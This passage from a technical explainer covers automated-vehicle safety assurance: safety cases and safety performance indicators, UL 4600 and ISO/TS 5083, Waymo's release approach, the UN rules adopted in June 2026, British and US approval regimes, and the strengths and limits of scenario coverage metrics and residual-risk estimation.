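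In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure that compares the conditions requested for each run with those the simulator produced. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. The procedure then separates valid failures of the driving system from duplicates, implausible events and generator errors. Cui and colleagues tried it on DriveArena, a generative simulator that responds to the tested car, with UniAD and VAD as the planners. The simulator fully realised 304 of 360 requests and partly realised the other 56. On a second set of routes, it fully realised 74 of 80.

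Even a fully realised run may contain an implausible event, so it still has to pass the validity check. Testers cannot estimate a crash rate from valid failures alone, because they deliberately request dangerous situations. They would also need to know how often each generated situation occurs on real roads.

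## The safety case: robustness argued from many kinds of evidence and monitored in service

No single test described so far can justify releasing a vehicle, because each leaves out something that matters on the road. Safety engineers therefore want a safety case, in which the manufacturer states its claims about the vehicle's safety in a particular use, explains why the evidence supports them, and keeps checking them after release.

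The safety case comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where nobody can measure safety by waiting for disasters. Its best-known advocate for automated vehicles is Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. He argues that a good test record does not show that the tests were the right ones, and that vehicles will keep meeting situations their designers did not expect. Before release, a developer should have good reasons to believe that the remaining surprises are rare, and a way to notice them quickly.

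Test results alone do not provide those reasons. A car's success in 2,000 simulated lane closures shows little unless the simulated cones resemble real ones and the closures resemble those in the city where the car will drive. A safety case makes these assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them.

### A fragment for closed lanes

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its driverless car responds safely to closed lanes within its ODD. The manufacturer makes this testable by specifying that the car wrongly enters a closed lane at most once in 10,000 closures and does not endanger others while avoiding one. The table shows part of an invented safety case for this claim.

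| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Perception recognises at least 99 per cent of closures from 60 metres or more | Recordings of real closures by day, at night and in rain, and track tests with wet cones | Cones in the city look like those in the tests |
| The planner treats a row of cones as a boundary, even if some are missing | Closed-loop simulation with varied spacing, and a sample repeated on a track | Real drivers let the car merge as often as simulated ones do |
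| The car still recognises closures if one sensor fails | Tests in which engineers switch off or obscure each sensor | Rain does not impair the remaining sensors too |
| If the car cannot merge, it stops away from fast traffic and gets help within two minutes | Tests of where it stops, and records of response times | Enough remote staff are on duty when many cars need help |

The manufacturer also has to argue that the sub-claims together are enough. In this example they are not, because none covers a police officer who directs traffic through the closed lane. A reviewer can spot that gap by reading the argument, but a list of passed tests might not reveal it.

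The claim depends on its assumptions as much as on the test results. If the city replaces its cones with low plastic barriers, the test results in the first row are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim.

### Indicators that can show a claim is false

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the manufacturer learns that the claim may be false. In the example, an obvious SPI is the number of times a car wrongly enters a closed lane.

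Suppose the fleet meets 5,000 closures a month. If its error rate is exactly at the claimed limit of one in 10,000, it will average half an error a month and make three or more errors in only 1.4 per cent of months, so three is a reasonable threshold. If the true rate is ten times the limit, the fleet will reach the threshold in about 88 per cent of months. If the rate is only twice the limit, it will do so in just 8 per cent, and the manufacturer would need to add up errors over a longer period to detect the excess.

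An indicator for a sub-claim can give earlier warning. The first row of the table allows 1 per cent of closures, or 50 a month, to go unrecognised until the car is within 60 metres. Eighty late recognitions in a month would be strong evidence against the sub-claim, even if every car still braked in time. A car cannot count closures that it never recognised, so the manufacturer has to find these worst failures through the city's roadworks records or by reviewing recordings.

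Unlike crashes, which are a lagging indicator, near misses and late recognitions are leading indicators that can reveal a problem before it causes a crash. The European Commission tested two possible leading indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of ordinary drivers, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. The figure for time to collision was 0.832. Both measures suit rear-end conflicts better than other failures, so a car that keeps a long following distance but drives through traffic cones would score well on them.

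In *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to a truck that reverses a semi-trailer into a loading dock. From a hazard analysis, they selected two safety goals: the truck must not collide, and it must not operate unless the required conditions hold. They then derived three measures from these goals, covering docking precision, confinement to the expected manoeuvring area, and robustness when conditions vary. They tested these with the CARLA simulator, a scale-model truck and a full-size one, and intended to use the same measures for monitoring in service. A logistics yard is far easier than a city street because vehicles move slowly and strangers are usually kept out, so the study demonstrates the procedure more than its ability to handle open traffic.

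### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

The main standard for judging safety cases is UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author. It lists the subjects that a safety case must address, from perception and machine learning to maintenance and the behaviour of passengers, and includes long lists of hazards that developers have tended to overlook. It also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) and an assessment of the safety case by people independent of the developers. It does not prescribe road tests or set a maximum crash rate.

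UL 4600's flexibility suits a field where designs differ widely, but it limits what conformity means. An assessor judges whether the safety argument is complete and well supported, not whether the vehicle meets a universal standard of safety, so two conforming manufacturers could accept different levels of risk.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, focuses on the engineering that produces the evidence for a safety case. It gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and combines work on component faults, inadequate functions and cybersecurity. It is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full ISO standard. A manufacturer could use it to organise development, then use UL 4600 to check the resulting safety case.

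### How Waymo argues for a release

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's approach, whose top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, as in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Waymo divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards arise from the vehicle's components and their design, behavioural hazards from how it drives, and operational hazards from running the service, for example when a passenger leaves a door open. Each group needs different evidence, so good results in collision-avoidance tests do not compensate for a weak plan for handling stranded cars.

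Waymo bases release decisions on several inputs, including predicted crash rates, hardware checks and the comparison with NIEON, its model of an attentive driver. It also reviews whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether the argument follows from it. In 2025 its researchers published criteria for reviewing the remaining risk of each new software release. Reviewing each release matters because a safety case for one version does not automatically apply to the next.

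Waymo has published the method but not the full safety case behind its service, so outsiders cannot see all the thresholds or how close a given release came to missing them. Outside auditors have examined parts of the operation, including Waymo's remote-assistance programme, which the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited in 2025. That audit is relevant to claims like the last one in the table above but provides no direct evidence about how the cars drive.

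### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the same technical requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. The regulation lets manufacturers sell a vehicle from one member country in the others without further controls, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada, and is a template that each country may write into its own law (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

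The new UN rules for automated driving systems differ from Regulation 157, which has a fixed list of tests. In March 2026, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the new rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and the summary of the global technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe the main requirements.

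| Requirement | What it could mean for closed lanes |
|---|---|
| An audited safety management system covering the whole life of the ADS | Somebody is responsible for finding out that the city has changed its cones |
| Credible test environments | The manufacturer shows that simulated wet cones affect the sensors much as real ones do |
| A safety case | Claims like those in the earlier table, with arguments and evidence |
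| Monitoring and reporting after release | The manufacturer looks for wrong entries into closed lanes and reports serious events |
| Storage of safety-relevant data | Investigators can establish whether the ADS was driving |

The management system matters because a safety case is out of date as soon as its assumptions change. MITRE's *Management of Safety Risk in Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes a formal risk programme as one in which a company systematically identifies and analyses hazards, reduces unacceptable risks, and collects data to monitor them.

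Regulators can check the manufacturer's results with confirmatory tests, in which an assessor runs scenarios chosen to suit the system, its ODD and its safety case. Under a European Commission proposal for guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and assessors can use simulation if the scenario is within the simulator's capability. If the ODD limits rainfall to 2.5 millimetres an hour, an assessor could stage a coned-off closure in drizzle, in rain at the limit and in a downpour. In the downpour, the car should not start, or should stop safely if already moving, even if it could get past the cones.

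According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International proposed describing confirmatory tests as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing. The proposal would also let assessors request evidence on additional scenarios. Using the tests to check accuracy makes a small number of them more useful, because an assessor can compare each result with the manufacturer's prediction. If a car passes but brakes a second later than predicted, the difference casts doubt on thousands of simulated results. Tests on public roads are an exception because nobody can repeat the same traffic exactly.

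### Which careful driver?

The UN rules require an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Regulation 157 used a similar phrase and quantified it, but the new rules leave manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard.

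A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives examples of two approaches a manufacturer may take. The manufacturer may compare the ADS with a reference driver, or define the behaviour expected of a careful driver and show that the ADS behaves that way. Neither approach is presumed better, and manufacturers may combine them. They must also account for national differences and ensure that any data they use on human drivers is appropriate.

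A small change in the reference driver can change the result. In the earlier cut-in, where the automated car closes at 8 metres a second from 15 metres away, the first reference driver of Regulation 157 needs 15.7 metres and crashes. A driver who starts braking a tenth of a second sooner needs 14.9 metres and avoids the crash. One manufacturer could call the crash unpreventable while another, using the slightly quicker driver, would count it as a failure. Assessors need to examine the choice of reference driver before they look at the score.

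### What the UN rules leave unsettled

The reporting rules do not cover every robustness failure. Manufacturers must report when an ADS fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for the stopped state that SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. But according to SAE's explanation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the text does not require a report if the car stops in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic while stopping. A car that halts in the only open lane at night would count as having reached the required state. In July 2026 the working group deferred collisions to which the stopping place may have contributed to its next phase of work. Until the group closes this gap, a manufacturer that wants to know whether its cars stop safely needs its own safety performance indicator (SPI).

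GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain has also listed requirements for manufacturers in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement. Japan has asked for a separate discussion of end-to-end systems, whose failures are hard to trace. The first two rows of the lane-closure table, for example, depend on an engineer being able to tell perception failures from planning failures. Developers of end-to-end systems may therefore need to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle.

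Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of members object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so, and the regulation would be adopted and enter into force on the same day. The secretary of the working party that drafted the rules also told AFP that they would take effect in January 2027, while UN News expected this in roughly a month. GTR 26 has been in the UN's registry since the vote on 24 June, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country turns it into national law.

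The accompanying guidance document is not final either. It is meant to help authorities interpret the rules consistently, including those on safety cases and the careful driver. Its drafters dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes in the summer of 2026, and a version went to WP.29 for its session of 16 to 20 November, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Adoption is planned for March 2027, so Regulation 185 could be in force for several weeks before its official guidance is adopted. A group that will revise both sets of rules holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

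### Approval in Great Britain and the United States

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a manufacturer can market a car as self-driving. The government must publish safety principles designed to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". An authorised company is responsible for how the car drives, and the Act makes it a criminal offence to give false safety information or withhold relevant information. Ministers must also monitor and report publicly on how authorised vehicles perform. They can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, so approval does not depend on the original safety case alone.

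The government aims to put the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under separate permits. The effect of the Act will depend largely on the detailed regulations and on how closely inspectors examine the evidence.

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve an ADS before deployment. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, most of which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a defect. Some states add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for testing and for driverless service. A company can therefore start carrying passengers without publishing its safety case or having a federal official read it, even if the case is poor.

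The US vote for GTR 26 does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin considering how to incorporate the rules, and must notify WP.29 in writing if it decides that it cannot. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA instead opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, with comments due by 31 July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems and driverless deployment. Voluntary guidance may help companies that already want to build a good safety case, but it does not let NHTSA require one from the others.

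### Persuasion, and who can check it

Critics object that a safety case rewards persuasive writing. The manufacturer chooses the claims, collects the evidence and writes the argument, so it has an incentive to emphasise what supports release. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for confirming evidence, and that they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe.

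An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with decades of service was already safe. When the manufacturer handed over the safety case, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. An outside adviser had supported the safety case's approval. A company whose autonomous cars have driven millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same mistake of assuming they are already safe.

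Regulators may also lack the staff and expertise to find such faults. Waymo's collision-avoidance programme had more than 13,000 scenarios, and checking them properly requires an understanding of the simulator and the reference driver. For a scheme covering low-speed automated vehicles, HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) proposed giving regulators a safety case report instead, because the full safety case might be impractical to scrutinise. However, a summary lets the manufacturer decide which difficulties to mention. Under the UN system, a weak assessment in one country can also give a vehicle access to markets in others. Skoglund and colleagues noted in 2025 that the UN's earlier assessment method offered limited practical guidance on structuring arguments or setting acceptance criteria, which makes uneven assessments more likely.

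Supporters reply that independent assessors can supply the missing expertise. Assessors help if they can see the underlying data, choose their own tests and refuse approval without losing future work. The Nimrod's adviser was also nominally independent, so outside approval is weak evidence unless these conditions hold. Confirmatory tests are better evidence because the manufacturer does not control their outcome, though an assessor can run only a few.

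Indicators are harder to explain away, provided the manufacturer commits to the threshold before seeing the data. In the lane-closure example, if the manufacturer has told the regulator that three wrong entries a month would put its claim in doubt, it cannot later present three as a success. It could still choose a lax threshold or count only the errors its own software detects, so the regulator has to approve both the threshold and the counting method.

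Indicators work least well for the rarest and most serious outcomes. Suppose a manufacturer claims at most one death per 100 million miles, and its fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, roughly Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026. Even if the true death rate were twice the claimed limit, the fleet would average only one death a quarter. The manufacturer would therefore have to rely mainly on leading indicators, such as late braking for pedestrians, and its safety case would need evidence that these predict deaths.

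## Whether coverage can be measured, and what it says about the remaining risk

A safety case must include an argument that the manufacturer has tested enough. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires test methods that ensure "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", but the standard does not specify how much is sufficient. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that engineers keep adding scenarios from road data and generators. The engineers reported no established method for deciding when a collection is comprehensive or realistic enough.

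Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, scenarios or combinations that the tests have exercised:

coverage = items tested / items in the set.

Coverage is easy to calculate once somebody has defined the set to be covered. People disagree about whether two testers would define that set the same way, and whether high coverage means that the residual risk, the risk of harm that remains after testing and repair, is low.

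### Values, pairs and combinations

Suppose a description of an ODD has six attributes: road type, speed, light, rainfall, traffic density and the state of the lane markings. Engineers divide each into five values, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and then choose 25 of them to test.

| What the tester counts | Items in the set | Fewest tests for 100% | Coverage with 25 well-chosen tests |
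|---|---|---|---|
| Single values (ODD-attribute coverage) | 30 | 5 | 100% |
| Pairs of values (pairwise coverage) | 375 | 25 | 100% |
| Sets of three values | 2,500 | 125 | 20% |
| Full combinations | 15,625 | 15,625 | 0.16% |

There are 15 ways to choose two of the six attributes, and each choice has 5 × 5 pairs of values, which makes 375 pairs in total. Every test contains 15 pairs, so 25 tests can cover all 375 if no pair repeats. Pairwise testing is popular because one or two conditions are enough to trigger many software faults. But some hazards, such as the earlier example of wet tarmac, darkness and oncoming headlights, need three conditions at once, and the 25 tests include only one in five three-way combinations. For the same tests, a manufacturer could truthfully report coverage of 100 per cent of pairs, 20 per cent of three-way combinations or 0.16 per cent of combinations of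 all six attributes.

### How bins change the score

Speeds and distances are continuous, so testers must divide their ranges into bins before they can measure coverage. The cut-in described earlier has four parameters. With three bins per parameter there are 81 cells, and 100 tests can reach all of them. With five bins there are 625 cells, and 100 tests cover at most 16 per cent of them. With ten bins, the figure is at most 1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues list the arbitrary choice of bins among the reasons to doubt coverage as a rule for when to stop testing.

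Wide bins can also hide a fault. A car that brakes too late whenever the gap is below 8 metres will pass a test at 9 metres, and that one test counts as covering the whole bin from 5 to 10 metres. Narrower bins would expose the fault but multiply the number of tests.

Some researchers avoid bins. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review from a European research project, describes a method by Glasmacher and colleagues that represents each scenario as an ellipsoid in the space of parameters. Parameter-space coverage is then

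volume of all the ellipsoids together / volume that scenarios could eventually fill.

The second volume is unknown, so the method estimates it by fitting a curve to how the filled volume grows as scenarios are added. This requires choosing a curve instead of bins, and the score reaches 100 per cent only with infinite data.

### Situation coverage and the SUNRISE metrics

Alexander and colleagues proposed situation coverage, the proportion of situations in a defined set that have been tested. They wanted a percentage that could realistically reach 100. Kilometres driven and failures found cannot provide one, because distance has no maximum and the total number of failures is unknown.

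A higher coverage score does not necessarily mean better tests. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) simulated up to five pedestrians beside a straight 99-metre road. Some moved at random, while others decided when to cross to create a conflict that the car could still avoid. With few pedestrians, those that made better decisions produced useful tests sooner but received lower coverage scores, because each test ended as soon as the conflict occurred and so covered fewer situations.

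The European project, SUNRISE, treats coverage as one of six kinds of scenario metric.

| Metric | What it describes | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the description contains all the necessary information | Both speeds and the state of the road |
| Coverage | How much of the ODD the scenarios span | Cut-ins by day and night, in dry weather and rain |
| Criticality | How urgent the danger is | A time to collision of 2 seconds |
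| Diversity | How much the scenarios differ from one another | Two cut-ins with gaps of 10 and 10.1 metres are nearly duplicates |
| Exposure | How often the scenario occurs in traffic | One close cut-in every 200 km |
| Complexity | How demanding the scenario is | The number and unpredictability of vehicles nearby |

SUNRISE's framework uses coverage to look for gaps and to support the safety case, and it uses exposure to weight the results. The review concludes that no single formula fully captures any of the six. It also notes that they can conflict, because highly critical scenarios tend to be rare, and adding many rare scenarios makes a collection more diverse but less like real traffic.

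A low coverage score can also be harmless if the missing tests are for combinations that do not occur, such as rain inside a tunnel. Removing these from the set of conditions to be tested legitimately raises the score. But a manufacturer could also remove inconvenient combinations by calling them irrelevant, so an assessor needs to see the list of exclusions.

### Graphs and generated worlds

Lists of attributes describe individual conditions better than they describe relationships between vehicles. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents a moment in traffic as a graph. Each road user is a node, and an edge between two nodes means that one is following the other, is in a neighbouring lane, or is coming the other way. The researchers defined 18 small patterns, such as a car with another ahead and a third alongside, and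 used software to search for them in larger scenes.

They applied this to 17,000 recorded scenes from six US cities in the Argoverse 2.0 dataset and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The patterns covered 62 per cent of the nodes overall. The comparison between the datasets is more useful than that total because it shows testers which scenes to add to the simulated set. A cut-out at a junction, in which the car ahead changes lane, appeared in 8.2 per cent of the recorded scenes but only 0.3 per cent of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in CARLA, at 42.3 per cent compared with 31.8 per cent in Argoverse. A tester who relied on the simulated scenes would therefore rarely test the cut-out.

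The 62 per cent figure still depends on 18 patterns that two people wrote down. Mühlenstädt and Bause therefore also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together in an abstract space. Testers can then look for recorded scenes with no simulated scene nearby. This method needs no list of patterns, but the network's training determines which scenes count as similar. Their analysis covers single moments and leaves out weather, so it complements attribute coverage rather than replacing it.

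Developers can also measure which situations their cars have already met on the road. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxonomy of 95 types of conflict from SHRP2, the US study of ordinary drivers. People label a small number of ten-second scenes, a vision-language model learns from them to label many more, and a small network learns to predict those labels from data that the car's perception software has already computed. Finding conflict types that a fleet has hardly met therefore takes little extra computation. The labels do not show how well the car handled the conflicts it did meet, and the small network can reproduce the larger model's mistakes.

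For generative simulators, the WM-Cov procedure of Cui and colleagues uses two main ratios:

realised coverage = requested conditions that occurred / conditions requested,

valid coverage = requested conditions with valid evidence / conditions requested.

Evidence is valid if the event is plausible and does not duplicate another. If a tester requests 50 conditions and the simulator produces 40, of which 30 contain valid evidence, the two scores are 80 per cent (40 of 50) and 60 per cent (30 of 50).

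Cui and colleagues showed that coverage can be misleading without the validity check. They compared ways of selecting 100 events from 1,219 produced by a traffic simulator, of which 690 were artefacts such as emergency stops caused by a broken map. Selecting for coverage alone gave 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts or otherwise invalid events. WM-Cov's combined score, which also considers risk, realism and duplication, gave 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with only slightly lower coverage (0.229 instead of 0.243). However, the result depends on the validity labels. In an audit of 141 events, exact agreement on the labels was only 41 per cent, mostly because of duplicates, although the audit identified the artefacts without error.

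WM-Cov also includes a stopping rule, which allows testing of a scenario family to end when recent runs have added little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and artefacts remain rare. However, many runs in a row can reveal nothing new even when rare failures remain undiscovered. A failure that occurs once in 200 runs has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in the latest 20.

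### Estimating what nobody has seen

All these scores are relative to a set that somebody defined. De Gelder and colleagues, in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), therefore distinguish coverage from completeness. Coverage concerns whether the collected scenarios include the relevant aspects of the ODD or of the driving data. They measure it with tags, or by the share of time and of relevant road users that the scenarios account for. Completeness concerns whether the data contain all the relevant details of the ODD. If nobody creates a tag for police officers directing traffic, tag coverage can reach 100 per cent even if no scenario includes them. The paper leaves a numerical measure of completeness to future work.

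One indirect way to assess coverage is to check whether new data still change the estimated distribution of manoeuvres. The SUNRISE review describes measures that compare the distribution in all the data with the distribution in part of it, and others that track how uncertain the estimated distribution is. Both kinds of measure approach zero as data accumulate, but neither has a natural threshold at which the data become sufficient.

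The coupon-collector approach gives a more definite answer. The name comes from the problem of how many packets a person must buy to collect every coupon in a series. Hauer and colleagues applied it to driving, with categories of scenario in place of coupons, and *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) follows their method. If a category makes up a share p of all scenarios, the chance of missing it in n independent observations is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident of having seen every one of K such categories, it is enough that

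n = ln(K / 0.05) / p.

This gives about 30,000 observations for a single category that makes up one scenario in 10,000, and 76,000 for 100 such categories. Engineers can also reverse the calculation. If they have recorded 76,000 scenarios and found nothing new, they can be confident that at most a few categories of that frequency are missing, and probably none. But they learn almost nothing about categories that occur once in ten million scenarios.

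The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, addresses all the unseen categories together. It estimates the probability that the next observation belongs to a category that has not appeared before:

unseen share ≈ f₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of categories that appeared exactly once. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded scenarios into types, and 40 types appear only once. The estimated unseen share is 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent, so about four of the next 1,000 scenarios should be of a new type. The reasoning is that many single appearances suggest many other types that the sample happened to miss.

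This figure sets an upper limit on the risk from unseen types. If the car failed in every unfamiliar scenario, these scenarios would add 0.4 per cent to its probability of failure per scenario. If it failed in 1 per cent of them, they would add 0.004 per cent. Both figures are measures of risk, though either may be far too high for a vehicle that meets thousands of scenarios a week.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the estimate's worst-case mean squared error as about 0.62/N. With 10,000 scenarios, that corresponds to an error of about 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate. The worst case requires rare types to make up a large share of traffic, which is unlikely when only 40 types appeared exactly once. If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, a standard formula gives an error of only about 0.09 points.

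The result also depends on how a type is defined. Splitting every type by weather and light would produce more types that appear only once, which would raise the estimate even though traffic had not changed. The observations must be independent and come from the conditions in which the car will drive, so recordings from a dry summer do not show how much is missing in winter. The estimate also applies only to the source of the sample. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on discoveries by AI systems, points out that if a generator sometimes produces invalid results, the estimate includes those too. For a scenario generator, it would measure how often the generator produces something new, including impossible traffic, and this may differ greatly from how often new situations occur on the road.

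A type of situation that appears only once in the data is not well tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which concerns machine learning in general, extends the Good-Turing approach to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. A developer who wants at least 20 recordings of each type could use it to estimate how much driving would involve types with fewer than 20.

### Many rare hazards

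A small share of situations not seen in testing can still account for most of the danger. Koopman argues that the hazards an automated vehicle meets may have a heavy tail, with many hazards that are each very rare but together make up most of the risk.

In a hypothetical example, a car has ten common hazards, each of which causes a failure once every 10 million miles, and 10,000 rare ones, each of which causes a failure once every billion miles. The common hazards cause one failure per million miles in total, and the rare ones cause ten. If engineers make the car handle all ten common hazards, the failure rate falls by only 9 per cent. Making it handle one rare hazard lowers the rate by less than 0.01 per cent. A million miles of testing would produce about 11 failures, nearly all with different causes, and fixing the causes of all of them would not noticeably improve the car.

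This would undermine a test programme that lists hazards and removes them one by one. The developer would need changes that help with many unlisted hazards at once, such as slowing down whenever perception is uncertain.

The Good-Turing estimate suggests a way to investigate whether the tail really is this heavy. If all 11 failures have different causes, f₁/N is 100 per cent, so nearly all future failures should have causes that the engineers have not yet seen. If nine of the 11 share two causes, repairing those two should help a great deal. Road tests in San Francisco and Phoenix exposed gaps in Waymo's scenario list, which suggests a long tail. But more than two-fifths of the missing events involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways, so adding one group of scenarios covered many of them.

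### Full coverage and the probability of failure

Zhao and colleagues put residual risk in terms of the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in service. If the ODD consists of n logical scenarios,

pfs = Σ eᵢ × fᵢ,

where eᵢ is the share of all scenarios that belong to logical scenario i, and fᵢ is the probability that the car fails in it. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event that the assessor chooses. The shares eᵢ make up the operational profile. An ODD only lists what can occur, so a coverage score based on the ODD includes neither eᵢ nor fᵢ.

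Suppose a developer divides an ODD into 100 logical scenarios, runs 100 tests in each, and the car passes all 10,000. Coverage of the logical scenarios is 100 per cent. But 100 passes in one logical scenario show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of failure there is no more than about 3 per cent. If that logical scenario makes up 20 per cent of what the car meets, the car's overall pfs could be as high as 0.6 per cent. Passing 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from traffic would limit the pfs to 0.03 per cent at the same confidence. The 10,000 evenly spread tests are therefore only as strong evidence of a low overall failure rate as 500 random ones.

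Scenario tests have another purpose, which is to find faults so that engineers can repair them. Zhao and colleagues compare the two methods for this purpose with a model from software testing. The car has one fault, a single failure reveals it, and the repair removes it completely without introducing another. If the fault causes failures in a share q of all scenarios, it survives t random tests with probability

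(1 − q)^t.

If it occurs in only one of n logical scenarios, where it causes failures in a share d of the tests, it survives t evenly spread tests with probability

(1 − d)^(t/n).

The table applies these formulas to two invented faults, with 10,000 tests and 100 logical scenarios. In the last row, the developer splits the tests equally between the two methods.

| | Fault in a rare scenario | Fault in a common scenario |
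|---|---|---|
| How much of traffic the scenario makes up | 0.1% | 20% |
| Failures when the scenario occurs | 5% | 0.1% |
| pfs before testing | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| Chance that the fault survives random tests | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Chance that it survives evenly spread tests | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Chance that it survives half of each | 0.06 | 0.35 |

A random programme includes only about ten tests of the rare scenario and 2,000 of the common one, while the evenly spread programme includes 100 of each. Random testing is therefore better at finding faults in scenarios that make up more than 1/n of traffic, here 1 per cent, and evenly spread testing is better for rarer ones. The developer doesn't know beforehand which kind of fault the car has. Splitting the budget is never the best choice in the table, but it avoids a survival chance of 0.61 or 0.90.

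Some faults occur in every logical scenario, such as a camera fault that makes the car miss pedestrians in dark clothing. Scenario tests are more likely than random tests to find such a fault only if they provoke it more often than ordinary traffic does. Suppose the fault causes failures in 0.02 per cent of traffic. If staged tests at night raise this to 0.1 per cent, the fault is almost certain to appear in 10,000 tests. If the tests take place mostly in daylight and provoke it in only 0.005 per cent of runs, the probability that all 10,000 miss it is 0.61, compared with 0.14 under random testing.

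For simplicity, the model leaves out partial repairs, repairs that create new faults, and the much higher cost of a random test on the road than a simulated one. It also assumes that testers choose ordinary examples within each logical scenario. If concentrating on difficult examples made the fault in the common scenario ten times as likely to appear, the fault's chance of surviving evenly spread tests would fall from 0.90 to 0.37. These simplifications affect the figures, but not the conclusion that neither method always finds more important faults.

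Finding more faults may not make the car much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite Edward Adams's study of large IBM software systems. By their account, over 60 per cent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that finds 50 such faults improves safety less than random testing that finds one "5-year bug", which causes failures 1,000 times as often as each of them. Random tests tend to find the faults that matter most because they cause failures most often. But even a 5,000-year bug would cause a failure about once a year in a fleet of 5,000 cars that drive continuously, and a developer who knows about it ought to repair it if it can kill somebody.

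### Coverage with exposure attached

Defenders of scenario-based testing can accept most of this. They use coverage mainly to find gaps, and the missing cut-outs in CARLA show that this works. A random sample of 10,000 scenarios may contain no child running out from behind a lorry, and a developer who checks coverage will notice the omission. Developers also do not have to spread tests evenly. Where simulation takes little compute, they can run a million tests of a common scenario instead of 100.

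They can also assign each scenario an exposure and calculate the pfs from the formula above. The SUNRISE review recommends weighting scenarios by exposure in the safety case, and Zhao and colleagues agree that scenario tests can support an estimate of residual risk if the distribution within and across logical scenarios is known. Importance sampling uses the same principle for individual runs. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether anyone knows the exposures well enough than about the mathematics.

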